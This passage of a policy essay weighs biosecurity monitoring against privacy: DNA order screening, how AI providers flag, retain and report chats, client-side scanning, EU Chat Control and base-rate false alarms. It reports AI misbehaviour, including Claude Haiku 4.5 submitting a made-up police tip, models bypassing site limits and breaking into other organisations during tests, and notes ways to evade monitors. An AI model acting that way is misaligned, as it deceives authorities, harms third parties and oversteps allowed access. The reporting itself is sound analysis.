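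Screening DNA orders mostly exposes researchers' unpublished work. A drug company's orders could show a rival what it is developing, perhaps before it has applied for a patent. Checking customers also exposes their names, addresses and employers. DNA manufacturers already receive the sequences to make them, so the extra risk comes from passing them to someone else. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the American industry of third-party screeners, which could bring many laboratories' orders together at a few contractors. Cryptographic screening is meant to reduce that risk by checking orders without letting the screener see them.

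Most DNA buyers would notice only some extra paperwork, and the benefit would be enormous if screening stopped one serious attack. Nobody can say how likely screening is to do that, and a front company like the one in the Munich exercise might still get through. Even so, no other biological monitoring offers so much prevention for so little intrusion on the general public.

### What the law requires

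Companies in the United States began screening DNA orders voluntarily. Hopkins attributes the recent push for regulation to security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents and the industry's own support for binding rules. Companies that pay for screening have a reason to want their competitors to pay for it too.

By late 2026 the executive branch had a new DNA screening policy, but it covered only federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which presented the Munich exercise, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close the gap and that the necessary text already exists. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to make synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology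 Security Framework* (2026). The bill would also create a site at NIST, the federal standards agency, for testing screening tools.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would place duties on sellers of synthetic genetic material, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes binding. In screening guidance published in October 2024, Britain asked suppliers to check orders and customers, but following the guidance is voluntary.

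American rules may influence foreign companies before any treaty does. If suppliers must screen to sell to American customers, Hopkins expects some foreign companies to start screening for commercial reasons. This would affect only companies that want American business. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. Companies that help write the standard may prefer one that is cheap to meet.

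### Controlling access to biological data

Some biosecurity researchers want to control information as well as materials. They worry most about data that would help a person judge which viruses could cause a pandemic, or help train an AI model to do so. They would limit the most dangerous data to vetted researchers, keep it out of public chatbots' training data, and leave most biological data open. They also suggest monitoring how people use specialised biological design tools, much as AI providers already check chatbot conversations.

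These controls would reduce the privacy of scientists rather than patients. An access system would record who had read which dataset, and a committee would have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A scientist at a small university in a poor country might struggle to qualify, even when studying an outbreak nearby. The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest for a narrow set of new results and weakens quickly as more results are restricted.

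Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 are meant to protect biotechnology from intruders without restricting what scientists may read. One would make the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, oversee the security of systems that hold genetic sequences and sensitive biometric data, as National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* explains. The other would have the Department of Homeland Security plan how to protect the biotechnology industry under existing rules. Better security would protect patients' privacy as well as dangerous data, so it involves much less of a trade-off than restricting access. But neither security nor access restrictions can do much about data that is already public, including the genetic sequences of tens of thousands of human viruses.

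## Monitoring what people ask AI systems and do on their devices

Companies that run commercial chatbots can read what users ask, including requests for help with a virus or a break-in. The leading AI developers already check these requests for misuse, largely under rules they wrote themselves. Their checks cover only what passes through their own servers, so they miss requests to models that people download and run at home. The debate over monitoring chatbots can therefore extend to whether people's computers should be searched.

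### How a provider checks a conversation

Providers differ in the details, but a worrying conversation can go through five stages.

1. Automated check. A *classifier*, software trained on examples of harmful and harmless text, scores the exchange. If the score for biological weapons, say, passes a set limit, the system may block the answer, flag the account, or both. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists blocklists and *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.
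2. Human review. Trained staff read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because software can miss intent and nuance.
3. Account action. The reviewer may dismiss the alert, or the company may close the account and any others the same person holds. OpenAI lets users appeal. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.
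4. Retention. The company keeps the flagged exchange for a set period.
5. Referral. In the gravest cases, staff tell the police.

The main technical argument for keeping conversations is that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that deleted each message after checking it would treat these attempts as unrelated, even if one worked.

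These checks are far from reliable, as Zhang's study of novices showed. They also block people with good reasons for asking, such as Hugging Face's staff while they investigated the July break-in.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

The table compares OpenAI's safety policy and API data rules with Anthropic's retention rules. Businesses use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Anthropic's rules include *How long do you store my data?*, which is for consumers.

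| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Automated signs of a policy violation or of planned violence | Automated signs of a policy violation |
| How long the company keeps data | API logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Flagged chats for up to two years, and their classifier scores for up to seven |
| Which customers are exempt | Businesses that OpenAI has approved for zero retention or reduced logging | Businesses with zero-retention agreements, with special rules for the most capable models |
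| When the company tells the authorities | When it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others | The retention rules set no threshold |

Anthropic's seven-year retention period applies to the score, not the conversation, but the score still records that software once classified a particular customer's chat as a violation. The period starts when the software flags the chat, and Anthropic does not promise in its policy to delete the score sooner if a reviewer finds the chat harmless.

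The exemptions have caused the most commercial friction. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the provider does not store a business's prompts or the model's replies after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms want this because they handle other people's confidential information. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models, even from customers with such agreements. Its staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when the software flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic predicted in its risk report that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

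OpenAI responded in August with a different design, Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Anthropic has since planned a similar concession, under which zero-retention customers would keep the data on their own servers or with a cloud provider.

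These exemptions all have limits. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse for manual review, whatever the customer's agreement says. It also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. A large company therefore could not rely on its contract to hide misuse of a model, though the notice would tell it that its exemption had been withdrawn.

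### Who gets reported, and how often

Constantin reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline for judging the figure, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the company's earlier rate at about 15 to 30 referrals a year. Two hundred a quarter is 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many.

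Much of the increase probably comes from a lower threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police, as quoted by Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism. The April 2026 policy commits it to notifying them, and allows for cases where the user never names a target, method or time. Between the two statements, eight people died in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI staff had wanted to report the alleged attacker's account months earlier, but managers decided against it. The company says it would refer the same account today.

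According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays USA Today's reporting, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages to ChatGPT, without the chatbot's replies. Officers visited the woman, who had saved many threatening messages from him, and arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. The woman's evidence confirmed what the chats suggested. In a case that rested on chats alone, the missing replies could matter a good deal, since they would show whether a user had raised a subject or was answering the chatbot.

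The police can also ask for data themselves. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American authorities the content of conversations, and a subpoena or court order before it gives them details such as who holds an account. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It notifies users before disclosing their data, unless notice would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive.

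| OpenAI's count of government requests | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account details and other non-content data | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

The newer figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and one of ten emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, it also sent 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, as the law requires.

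None of these counts separates biological or cyber misuse from other cases. OpenAI published the referral figure in an announcement about violence prevention, and its policy is mostly about shootings, bombings and threats. The figures show that OpenAI refers users to the police, and does so more often than it used to, but not how many people planning biological attacks, if any, it has caught.

### Models that run at home

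None of the five stages works on an open model that someone runs on their own computer. The developer has no text to classify, no account to close and no record to hand over under a warrant. Users can also remove the model's safety training.

Most people who run models privately have ordinary reasons for it. A doctor may not want to send patients' notes to another company, and a journalist may need to protect a source. Running a model locally gives them the confidentiality that large businesses get through zero-retention contracts, and they don't need a provider's approval.

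*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says open models make it easier for terrorists to misuse AI. It argues that AI companies should detect and prevent malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. But developers of open models cannot screen requests to copies that people run on their own hardware. They can decline to release a dangerous model, but they cannot recall it once people have downloaded it. After that, a government that still wants to know what people ask would have to monitor either the hardware that runs the model or the device on which they type.

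### How client-side scanning works

Client-side scanning was designed for a different purpose, to check messages on encrypted services. WhatsApp and Signal, for example, use *end-to-end encryption*, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, so the company running the service cannot read the messages. A scanner on the sender's phone can check a message before the app encrypts it.

1. An organisation compiles a list of fingerprints of forbidden files, or trains a classifier to recognise forbidden content. The maker of the phone or the app installs it through an update.
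2. When the user is about to send or upload something, the scanner computes its fingerprint or score on the device.
3. If the fingerprint is on the list, or the score is high enough, the device reports the match. If not, nothing leaves the phone except the message itself.
4. A reviewer checks the match and may pass it to the authorities.

Apple announced the best-known plan for client-side scanning in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photos being uploaded to Apple's online storage with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. That autumn, Harold Abelson and 13 other computer scientists and security researchers, several of them pioneers of modern encryption, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which became the standard case against client-side scanning.

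The first objection is that the list of fingerprints is secret. Users cannot check what is on it, because a fingerprint does not reveal the picture it came from and nobody could lawfully publish the originals. A government could order the company to add a protest leaflet or a leaked document without outsiders noticing, and the phone would search for it with the same software.

The scanner is also a security weakness. It has to read private material on every device, so an intruder who took control of it could read that material too. Attackers can study it because they have a copy on their own phones. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted its matching software and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Someone with the same knowledge can send an innocent person a harmless-looking picture that triggers a report, or alter a forbidden picture so that the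 scanner misses it.

Finally, the scanner examines innocent content, because it searches everyone's phone, while police with a warrant search only a suspect's. This makes it bulk collection in spirit, even if most of the results stay on the device.

Supporters reply that designers can keep the matching narrow and open to audit. Apple would have scanned only pictures being uploaded to its servers. Its list would have included only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, so that no single government could add an entry by itself, and Apple would have published a code allowing anyone to check that every phone had the same list. Its staff could not have opened any pictures until an account reached about 30 matches. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's GCHQ and its cyber security arm, argued in 2022 that companies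 could use client-side scanning safely in many circumstances.

These safeguards answer part of the first objection. They would make it much harder for one government to change the list secretly, but would not stop a law that openly required a longer one. They do little about the other two objections. Apple paused the plan within a month and dropped it in 2022.

The reply is also weaker for AI and biology than for child abuse images. Investigators can fingerprint a known photograph, but a dangerous question can be worded in many ways, so a scanner would have to classify text by its meaning. An auditor can confirm that two phones have the same classifier but not predict what it will flag. A scanner could instead look for the files of a known open model, but retraining or compressing the model changes the fingerprint.

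### The European precedent

The closest legal precedent is the European Union's proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material, which critics call "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Commission proposed it in May 2022. National authorities could have asked a court or an independent body for a *detection order* requiring a messaging service to scan what its users exchanged. An order could have lasted up to 24 months for abuse images and 12 months for *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. The orders would have covered encrypted services. A company that cannot read its users' messages could have complied only by weakening the encryption or by scanning messages on users' devices.

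In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude encrypted messages. The member states, meeting as the Council, considered scanning devices with the user's consent but could not agree. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory orders and letting companies continue to scan voluntarily.

Even the voluntary scheme nearly ended, because the temporary exemption from EU privacy law that it relied on lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament had refused an extension by a single vote. In July the member states revived the exemption until April 2028. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that Parliament had voted 314 to 276 to reject the text, but that rejection at that stage needed 360 votes. Mondaq gives different figures and describes the vote as a second refusal, without explaining how the measure survived.

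Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta are therefore allowed to search unencrypted messages again, Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports. The exemption does not cover content that is, was or will be end-to-end encrypted. The words "will be" rule out client-side scanning of such messages, because that scanning happens before encryption.

The permanent law was still under negotiation on 1 December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of it too. They still disagreed about whom to scan, and about whether companies might search for new images and grooming as well as known material. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described two options. Services could be allowed to scan all their users voluntarily, which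 would be bulk collection, or be obliged to scan suspects, which would be targeted surveillance. A sixth round of talks on 29 September failed to settle the dispute (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By late November, Parliament was insisting on targeted scanning with a judge's approval, and the Council was apparently considering how to get round Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The next meetings were due on 2 and 8 December.

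Child protection is about the strongest case for scanning. The crime is common, almost everyone abhors it, and the police hold large collections of known images to match against. Yet more than four years of negotiation have not produced a duty to scan devices. The July rules are also stricter about software's guesses than about matches to known images. Kosmo notes that if the software flags a new image or possible grooming, a person must confirm the result before the company reports it. Every alert about a biology question would be a guess of that kind.

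### A student's question

Suppose a microbiology student writing an essay on pandemics asks an AI model why some strains of bird flu spread through the air between mammals and others do not, and then how researchers tested this. Her questions are legitimate, but a classifier might still flag them. The table shows what would happen to her questions under three arrangements. The first two exist, and the third is hypothetical. The first includes Anthropic's retention periods and OpenAI's referral rule as examples.

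| Stage | Ordinary chatbot account | University account with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Open model on a laptop with a compulsory scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types the questions | The provider's software reads them | OpenAI's software reads them | The scanner reads them on the laptop |
| Software flags them | The provider stores the chat | The university receives the full alert, and OpenAI's staff see a category and severity | The laptop sends a report to whoever runs the scanner |
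| Someone reviews them | The provider's reviewer reads the chat and its context | University staff may read the chat | An official or contractor reads the flagged passage, perhaps without the essay around it |
| The reviewer finds nothing wrong | The provider may keep the chat for two years and the score for seven | The university decides how long to keep it | The law behind the scanner would decide |
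| The police learn of it | Only if the provider sees an imminent and credible risk, or they obtain a warrant | If the university reports her or chooses to share the chat, or they obtain a warrant | Possibly at once, if the law required automatic reports |

If the student uses an ordinary account, she might never learn that a stranger had read her questions, and there would probably be no further consequences. If she uses a university account, OpenAI's staff can't see her questions, but people who know her and can discipline her may be able to. That could be worse for her, although they can also more easily find out that her questions are for an essay.

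Without the scanner, only the student would see what she asked the local model. A scanner able to read those questions could also read her lecture notes, drafts and messages to friends, whether or not she had asked an AI system anything. A chatbot provider, by contrast, sees what she chose to send it.

### Which device-level proposals exist

The existing proposals concern specialised machines. Hendrycks and colleagues want the high-end AI chips used in data centres, not those in phones, to report their location. In a 2024 framework, the US government asked makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, to build in sequence screening. This is technically client-side scanning, because the machine checks each order before carrying it out, but it examines only genetic sequences, on equipment that few people own.

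None of the prominent schemes put forward in 2026 would scan personal computers for open models or for what people ask them. The fear that a later scheme might do so is reasonable, because the argument for provider monitoring applies equally to a model that runs at home, and because the European Commission has proposed scanning encrypted messages for another purpose. But a capable attacker could easily avoid such a scanner. Someone planning to make a pathogen could run the model on an old computer that never went online and never received the update installing the scanner, while the scanner kept reporting on students and other ordinary users.

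## False alarms and missed cases when the event is rare

The microbiology student would be one of many innocent people flagged. A system that checks a whole population for a very rare kind of person will report far more innocent people than guilty ones, even if it is seldom wrong about any one person, because there are so few guilty people to find. This applies to chat classifiers, device scanners, air samplers and DNA screening.

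### How likely an alarm is to be real

The *base rate* is the share of the monitored population or events that is dangerous. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that do. An investigator also needs to know the chance that a given alarm is real. People often confuse that chance with sensitivity, but a detector that catches 99 per cent of plotters may still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm.

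Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, connects these quantities. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. For a person picked at random, the chance of being dangerous and setting off an alarm is *b × s*. The chance of being harmless and setting one off is *(1 − b) × f*. Every alarm arises in one of these two ways, so

*chance that an alarm is real = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f).*

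If the detector catches nearly every dangerous case, half of its alarms will be real only when the false alarm rate *f* is about as low as the base rate *b*, which is very hard to achieve when the danger is very rare.

### A billion users

Suppose an AI service has one billion users, 100 of whom are plotting a massacre. Its detector has a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so it flags 99 of the plotters, misses one, and also flags about one million other users. Only about one in 10,000 alarms is real.

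The detector has some value, because an alarm raises the chance that a user is a plotter from one in ten million to about one in 10,000. But it still leaves a million people to investigate. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would find one more plotter without reducing that number. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in ten million.

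Real classifiers may have false-alarm rates well below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic let contractors hold 133 million chats with its bioweapon filters off and later used another of its models to search them for harmful biological content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

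Sixty-two flags in 133 million chats is about one in two million, but people have many chats. If a billion users had 100 each a year, that rate would produce about 47,000 flags. Even if the software also caught 99 plotters, only about one flag in 470 would be real. The review also provides little evidence about sensitivity, because Anthropic had no known plotters among its contractors for the software to catch or miss.

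### A second test

An obvious improvement is to test the flagged people again. Suppose the second test has the same error rates and is *independent* of the first, meaning that a harmless person flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other harmless person to be flagged by the second. About 1,000 of the million false alarms then remain, along with 98 of the 99 correct ones. About 9 per cent of the alarms are now real, but the tests have missed two plotters instead of one.

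A third independent test would leave 97 true detections and one false alarm. Three ordinary detectors in a row would be enough if their errors were independent, but independence is hard to achieve.

Tests are rarely independent, because they tend to make mistakes about the same people. A virologist asks how viruses spread, orders viral genes and reads papers on transmission. Software that judges her by those activities is likely to flag her, however many times it is run. Suppose that a tenth of the people the first test wrongly flagged are like her, and the second test flags all of them too. Then those 100,000 people remain flagged, along with about 900 others, and only about one alarm in 1,030 is real. Human reviewers can repeat the software's mistakes if they know its result and are inclined to trust it.

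Tests are more nearly independent when they use different evidence. For example, whether a company has real premises and staff has little to do with which genes it orders. But a plotter can prepare for both tests, as the front company in the Munich exercise did.

### A million DNA orders

If the first detector screens one million DNA orders, ten of them malicious, it will catch 9.9 of the ten on average and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless orders. Only about one in 100 flagged orders will be malicious.

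| Population and test | Truly dangerous | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billion users, one test | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One billion users, two independent tests | 100 | 98 | 2 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One billion users, two tests that share a tenth of their false alarms | 100 | 98 | 2 | 100,900 | 1 in 1,030 |
| One million DNA orders, one test | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

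The detector is as accurate as before, but an alarm on a DNA order is about 100 times likelier to be real, because one order in 100,000 is dangerous, compared with one user in ten million. Screening orders also produces one-thousandth as many false alarms. The supplier can hold the parcel while someone telephones the customer, who probably expects questions. The check does not catch plotters who get their DNA some other way.

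The base rate can be even higher when monitoring AI agents inside a laboratory. Agents misbehaved in 8 per cent of runs in the AI Security Institute's July tests, and at that rate about 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. The rate in ordinary use is surely much lower, because the agents in those tests had open internet access. Still, developers monitoring their own riskiest experiments have far less reason to worry about false alarms than a government monitoring the public.

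### Data mining against terrorism

American agencies began searching large databases for terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute expected this to fail because terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to form a pattern. Banks, by contrast, can train software to recognise card fraud because they see thousands of frauds and soon learn which alarms were right.

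Jonas and Harper preferred to start from a known suspect and follow the links. Before the September 2001 attacks, the government was already looking for two of the hijackers, and shared addresses and telephone numbers could have led investigators from them to others. This kind of targeted surveillance avoids most of the base-rate problem because the associates of a known terrorist are far more likely than the average person to be terrorists. However, it needs a first suspect, so it may miss a loner with no record. It also does not by itself justify collecting everyone's records so that the links are ready to search. A federal oversight board later found little benefit in the telephone-records programme that did so.

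The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, similarly concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Its committee, led by a former defence secretary and a former president of MIT, did see some use for such software in helping analysts decide where to spend their time. The committee's conclusion carries particular weight because, unlike Cato, it had no libertarian position to defend.

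Both studies are old, and today's language models analyse text far better than the software of 2008 did, which should reduce false alarms. But nobody has the examples of real plots needed to check a claim that a new detector would catch 99 per cent of them.

### BioWatch

The Department of Homeland Security's BioWatch network, which has sampled the air of American cities since 2003, shows that a good laboratory test can produce only false alarms of an attack. In 2012 the department's chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, wrote that laboratories had run more than seven million BioWatch tests without a false positive. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the system had raised 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, none of them caused by an attack.

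The two statements are compatible. The tests had generally found real genetic material, often from the bacterium that causes tularaemia or its close relatives, which live naturally in the environment. Garza counted such a result as correct because the material was there, but for a city official deciding whether to hand out antibiotics, it was a false alarm.

BioWatch raised 149 alarms in more than seven million tests, or fewer than one in 47,000, a rate far below the 0.1 per cent in the example. All were false, because there was no attack to detect. For the same reason, the record can't show whether BioWatch would detect a real attack. GAO found that the department lacked reliable information about what the system could detect, and recommended against upgrading it until the department had that information.

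### Outages, a false tip and a missed break-in

Reports of rogue AI can also be false alarms, since most strange computer behaviour has more ordinary causes. On 16 November 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that "SI", or superintelligence, might be contributing to a run of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines. He was repeating an unnamed technology expert's theory that programs able to write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) noted that he offered no technical evidence. He also said he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reported that he didn't explain that figure, and that the federal cybersecurity agency had told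 him the failures were unrelated.

The evidence points to separate faults. The worst failure halted flights across the country for nearly five hours on 13 November. Officials traced it to a router that a contractor, L3Harris, had installed at a radio site in Arkansas. The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* reported that the FAA's network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted 17 of its 22 regional control centres. L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper cable to fibre. It didn't say why 68 devices of the same model had worked normally, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft reported a shortage of network capacity. IBTimes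 UK found no official or company with evidence of malicious AI.

Chance alone can produce clusters of failures, though Mullin said that he doesn't always believe in coincidences. If big, newsworthy system failures are independent and average one a week, about one week a year will have four or more. A cluster is a reason to look for a common cause, but it is weak evidence for any particular one.

In the second case, an AI system raised the false alarm itself. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* called this the first known case of a rogue AI apparently trying to give the authorities a false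 tip.

Anthropic's account supports a milder description. The company had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic thinks from the transcript that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change its view. This is the company's reading of its own records, but it fits the task, since a model told to make up an example of using a tip form will probably make up a tip.

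The tip did no known damage. The police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, although officials haven't explained why. If AI agents start sending many such tips, a smaller share of tips will be genuine and the police will need stricter filters. The model left the name and contact fields blank. A frightened witness might do the same, so a stricter filter could also discard real evidence.

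The incident was also a missed case. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Organisations typically keep activity logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder. After a slightly longer delay, a victim could therefore have no logs left to check. Anthropic has since added controls that, in its tests, blocked every incident in its report, but those tests don't show how many unknown incidents the controls would miss.

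A detector also misses cases in records it never receives. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three break-ins at other organisations. Anthropic (2026) later admitted that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found that they contained a fourth break-in, from January. The wider review eventually covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Although Anthropic owned all of these records and knew what it was looking for, its first search found only three of the four cases now known. A government searching other people's systems could hardly expect to find a larger share.

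### Whether one success would justify the false alarms

Supporters of broad monitoring can accept this arithmetic. They reply that preventing one catastrophe may justify a million false alarms, particularly if an alarm leads only to a mild check, such as questions from a freedom officer in Bostrom's design.

On money alone, investigating a large number of false alarms can be worthwhile. Reading a million flagged accounts for half an hour each would take 500,000 hours, or about 310 full-time staff for a year. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50 million. Investigating each account for a full week would cost $4 billion, which is the value of 400 lives at the $10 million per life that Caplan used. If an attack could kill a million people, a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing it would justify spending $4 billion.

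Staffing the programme would be harder than funding it. The week-long version would need about 25,000 investigators, nearly twice the number of special agents in the FBI. Many would have to come from work on named suspects, where a lead is much more likely to be real, so the programme could cause them to miss cases elsewhere.

The harm to innocent people depends on whether the check stays mild. If one false alarm in 100 led to a police visit, officers would visit 10,000 innocent people, about 100 for every plotter found. An ACLU report published in October 2026 suggests how a flag can lead to harsher treatment. American police use software that searches number-plate camera records for suspicious travel patterns. Officers may then look for a minor traffic offence to justify stopping the driver, and in some documented cases they hid the real reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly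 pulling motorists over*. One woman says an officer stopped her on a cross-country trip because a system had flagged her movements. Such accounts don't show how often the software is wrong, but drivers can't correct a mistake if they never learn why the police stopped them.

False alarms also accumulate. A system that wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people each year would flag about one person in 20 at least once in 50 years. In practice, it would repeatedly flag people like the virologist, who might reasonably move to another field of research.

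The defenders' reply is weakest where it assumes that staff would recognise a real plotter. If only one flagged file in 10,000 belonged to a plotter, a reviewer who spent half an hour on each file would see one about every three years. People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the 99 plotters flagged by the software, the system would miss about 31 of the original 100, compared with the one missed by the software alone.

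After repeated false alarms, people also learn to wait before acting on one. The journalist David Willman reported in 2012 that local health officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch reading. They were right each time, but the same habit would lead to deaths in a real attack.

A mild check is much easier to defend for DNA orders. If each alarm took half an hour to review, one reviewer could get through all 1,010 in about four months, and about ten of them would be real.

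## How monitoring agencies have exceeded their authority, and which checks held

Monitoring remains a mild intrusion on innocent people only while the agency running it keeps to its stated purpose. The fullest record of agencies exceeding their authority comes from the United States, largely because burglars, leakers, judges and congressional investigators have exposed its agencies' files. That record omits misuse that nobody discovered, so it can't show how often agencies misuse monitoring. It is more useful for comparing the restraints tried afterwards.

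### Political targeting

In 1956 the FBI started COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt the American Communist Party, which had real ties to Moscow. Over the next 15 years it extended the programme to other socialists, the Ku Klux Klan, Black civil rights and nationalist groups, and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked, and used informers to turn groups against one another.

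The bureau's pursuit of Martin Luther King also began with a security concern. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap in 1963 because one of King's advisers had past communist links. The FBI later bugged King's hotel rooms. In 1964 it mailed him some of the recordings with an unsigned letter, which he read as a suggestion that he kill himself.

J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the COINTELPRO programme in April 1971, only after activists had broken into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, the month before and sent the stolen files to newspapers. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975 and 1976 and found that the executive branch had consistently spied on people without warrants because of their political views rather than any genuine threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence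 and Securing America Act* (2025).

In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that let the FBI open a full domestic security investigation only when specific facts pointed to violence or another crime. The bureau had more than 21,000 domestic security investigations open in 1973, and fewer than 1,000 by the end of 1976. The guidelines explain at most part of that drop, because the number had already fallen a long way before they took effect. They were easy to undo, since a later attorney general could rewrite them. John Ashcroft loosened them in 2002, and since 2008 agents have been able to open an "assessment" of someone without specific evidence of wrongdoing.

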